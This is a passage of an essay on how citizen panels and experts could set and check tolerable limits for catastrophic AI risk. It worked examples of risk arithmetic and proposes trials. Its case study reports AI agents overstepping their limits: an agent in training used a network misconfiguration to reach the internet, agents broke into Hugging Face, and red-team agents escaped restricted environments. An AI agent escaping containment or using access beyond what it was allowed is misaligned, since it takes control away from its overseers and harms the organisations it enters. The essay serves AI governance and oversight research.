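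Narayanan and Kapoor could object that all three experts may be wrong. That is a serious problem for the 2 per cent limit, where a release goes ahead because nobody's estimate is higher. It matters at the other end too. Toby Ord and two colleagues examined very low estimates, including those for the Large Hadron Collider, a later particle accelerator. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, an expert's calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

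P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose a fourth expert argues that the risk from the release is only 0.0001 per cent, well within the strictest limit. There is a 1 in 100 chance that her argument contains a serious mistake, and in that case the risk is 0.5 per cent. The full risk is then

(0.99 × 0.0001%) + (0.01 × 0.5%) ≈ 0.005%,

or five times the limit. As in Freudenburg's calculation, almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. For now, a limit of 0.001 per cent is therefore close to a ban, because hardly any argument about AI is reliable enough to show that a system meets it. Kent's comparison with radiation rules pointed to a limit of about 1 in a million billion a year, which no argument could establish. Citizens may want a ban, but somebody should tell them that they are choosing one.

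### A division of labour

The example suggests that the public could choose the questions, the harms and the limit. Experts would estimate the risk separately and publish their figures and reasons without negotiating them.

The experts would submit sealed estimates before they knew the limit, so they could not adjust their figures to fall on one side of it. The citizens would choose the limit without seeing the estimates, which might otherwise influence their idea of what is tolerable. Then the organizers would publish everything. If the citizens raised a danger that the experts had overlooked, the experts could change their estimates, provided they published the old ones and explained the changes.

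Secrecy at the start conflicts with the 1996 committee's aim of having analysis and discussion inform each other throughout. People may also have good reasons to change a limit after they see what it rules out. They could keep both versions on record so that readers can judge whether they learned something or gave in to pressure.

Citizens would also have to say what the limit applies to. Suppose they accept 0.05 per cent for each release, and five companies each release 20 systems. If every release is exactly at the limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

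1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

Someone who is comfortable with the first figure may be horrified by the second.

People also cannot sensibly choose a limit without knowing what they would get in return. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a hacking system called GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical". According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said its researchers had used the system to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. This is a benefit because the browser's developers can fix the flaws before criminals find them. But the figure comes from OpenAI itself, so a citizens' panel would need experts to estimate the benefits as independently as the risks.

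The division of labour breaks down when a value choice is part of a model's structure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths and "severe disruption to the social and political global order" as examples of catastrophic harm. Suppose experts agree that a release has a 0.03 per cent chance of killing millions and a 0.07 per cent chance of severe disruption that kills few people. The release is within a limit of 0.05 per cent if only deaths count, but over it if both harms count, because the total is then 0.1 per cent.

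Citizens can settle that question in advance by saying that both kinds of harm count, but they cannot define "severe disruption" well enough to cover every case. A modeller will still have to decide whether the term includes a government that keeps holding elections but relies on an AI company for most of its decisions. She will be making a political judgement during a technical task, and may not notice.

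Other choices are harder to spot. A modeller who assumes that a rival would soon release a similar system will find that her own company's release adds very little risk. She may be right, but if every company's modeller assumes this, each release will appear to add little, and the total risk can still be large. Another modeller may include a step in which governments contain the damage, and the probability she gives it will depend on how much she trusts governments. Modellers also have to decide what to accept as evidence. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, asked who decides this, and which risks are worth addressing, when a company invites outsiders to look for faults on its own terms.

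Experts can run the model with different structural assumptions and ask citizens about the ones that change the decision. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.02 per cent and the acceptable limit is 0.05 per cent. One assumption that could double the risk would not change the decision, because 0.04 per cent is still acceptable. Two such assumptions together would give 0.08 per cent, so modellers have to test combinations as well. These tests would probably reduce a long list of hidden choices to a shorter one that citizens could discuss. They would miss choices that every modeller makes the same way without thinking, which is a reason to include modellers who disagree.

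Some participants will reject the question because nobody has consented to the risk. Organizers should let a panel give that answer and not record it as a risk limit of zero, because the same people might accept a considerable risk that everyone had agreed to.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training used a mistake in the company's network settings to get limited internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems, evaluating them, and doing any work in which they used tools. In August, OpenAI had reported that it paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

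OpenAI set its own conditions for ending the pause. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) quoted a broader condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Neither condition included a probability or a limit.

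The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's red team had used AI agents, which found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and cut off internet access during training.

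The diagnosis that the 1996 committee recommended starts with who is exposed and what people know. Organisations whose computers an escaped agent might enter were the most directly exposed, and OpenAI has told more than 100 of them about unauthorized activity by its agents. A much more capable system could harm almost anyone if it escaped. OpenAI's staff, its customers and people who might benefit from its research also had an interest in how long the pause lasted. Red-teaming can reveal a good deal about whether an agent can escape, but very little about whether an escape would lead to a catastrophe.

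OpenAI made the decision, and it seems to have had wide freedom under the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, to require companies to monitor their systems during training for signs of a serious incident. The request suggests that the law probably didn't already require this.

Much of the evidence was secret, partly for the good reason that publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. The National Academies committee advised organisations to ask whether claims of confidentiality were keeping a process closed and, if so, whether anyone could review those claims. An earlier inspection of OpenAI's monitoring by two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, fell short of this advice. The groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws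 in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. They also said they had not verified the company's repairs to the faults they found.

There are better arrangements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that the confidential material it left out was not important to its conclusions unless otherwise noted. A citizens' panel that trusted METR could rely on a statement like that without seeing the material. In November OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as resident assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can check the company's technical claims, but nobody chose them to say how much risk the public will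 accept.

A public body would be a better convener than the company. The American and British governments have AI institutes that test OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Either institute would understand the evidence, but their agreements give them no power over training. The American one may also lack political support, since President Trump said the week the pause became public that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". California's legislature could require a consultation when it next amends SB 53.

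No agency could have assembled a representative panel, briefed it and let it deliberate in 11 days. But OpenAI expects to pause again, so this decision is closer to the committee's class of repeated decisions with wide impact than to a unique one. A standard procedure would suit it. Before the next incident, the public could help write the conditions for restarting, which the company could then apply quickly.

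Such conditions could connect a public limit to something engineers can test. Suppose a panel accepts a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe from each training run. If experts think 1 escape in 100 would end in catastrophe, the company can tolerate a 5 per cent chance of an escape, because 1 per cent of 5 per cent is 0.05 per cent. If they think 1 escape in 10 would end in catastrophe, the company can tolerate only a 0.5 per cent chance.

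Suppose also that each red-team trial fairly imitates a training run. If the chance of an escape were 5 per cent, 60 trials in a row would pass without one less than 5 per cent of the time, so 60 clean trials would be reasonable evidence that the company had met the looser standard. The stricter standard would take about 600 clean trials. After any escape, engineers would fix the fault and start counting again. Real agents may find routes that the trials miss, and the experts' figure for what happens after an escape is still a judgement. But the public would know what the company had to show before it restarted, and outsiders could check whether it had done so.

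OpenAI has moved some way towards written standards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company now requires a safety case throughout training and can stop a system's output within 35 seconds of being told to. A panel could start by choosing the tolerability limit for that safety case.

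### Where the sides part, and trials that could settle it

People who want to keep risk estimates separate from public debate expect contact with the public to distort the estimates. An institute could test this with 60 forecasters and 40 questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether an outside evaluator will report that an AI agent has escaped from a test. Half the forecasters would answer privately. The rest would first meet a citizens' panel that had announced the highest probability it would tolerate for each event. If the second group's answers cluster just below those limits, the fear of distortion is justified. If they are more accurate than the private group's because the citizens thought of something useful, the case for combining modelling with deliberation is stronger.

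The sides also disagree about how numbers affect discussion. Organizers could randomly assign citizens to groups and give some groups only a diagram of how a catastrophe might happen, and others the same diagram with either three experts' separate estimates or a single average. Other groups would get estimates ten times as high, labelled as hypothetical. Observers who did not know which briefing a group had received would count its questions about matters outside the model. If groups that see numbers ask fewer of these questions, or if the limits groups choose rise and fall with the hypothetical estimates, assemblies should choose their limits before they see any figures.

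Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasting skill are partly testable too. Researchers could collect 300 unrelated events to which forecasters give a 1 per cent chance, such as a week-long failure of a particular online service. If the forecasters are right, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events will happen (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so seeing none would suggest that they exaggerate rare risks. Seeing ten or more would suggest that they understate them. Poor results would be a strong reason not to give an assembly their figures, though good results would not prove that they can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

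The proposed division of labour assumes that experts can identify most of the value choices in their models. To test this, three teams could build separate models of the same release from the same evidence, and a citizens' panel could then look for value choices the teams had not declared. If changing a few value choices accounts for most cases in which an estimate crosses the limit, citizens can decide those and leave the rest to the experts. But the estimates cannot usefully be separated from values if the panel keeps finding undeclared choices that reverse the decision.

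To help decide who should set the limit, citizen panels in several countries and a panel of risk specialists could each propose one for the same release. If the citizens' limits range from 0.001 to 2 per cent, one assembly's answer is a poor guide to what the public will tolerate. If the citizen panels agree closely but differ from the specialists, letting specialists choose would impose a level of risk that the public rejects. If everyone agrees, who sets the limit makes little difference to the decision. Cremer and Kemp could still argue that people have a right to be asked, which no trial can settle.

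Finally, people disagree about whether a company would keep to a limit that the public had helped to set. OpenAI could test this at its next pause in training. Before then, a public body would consult people on the conditions for restarting, and OpenAI would publish them. Before training resumed, OpenAI's resident assessors would report whether it had met them.
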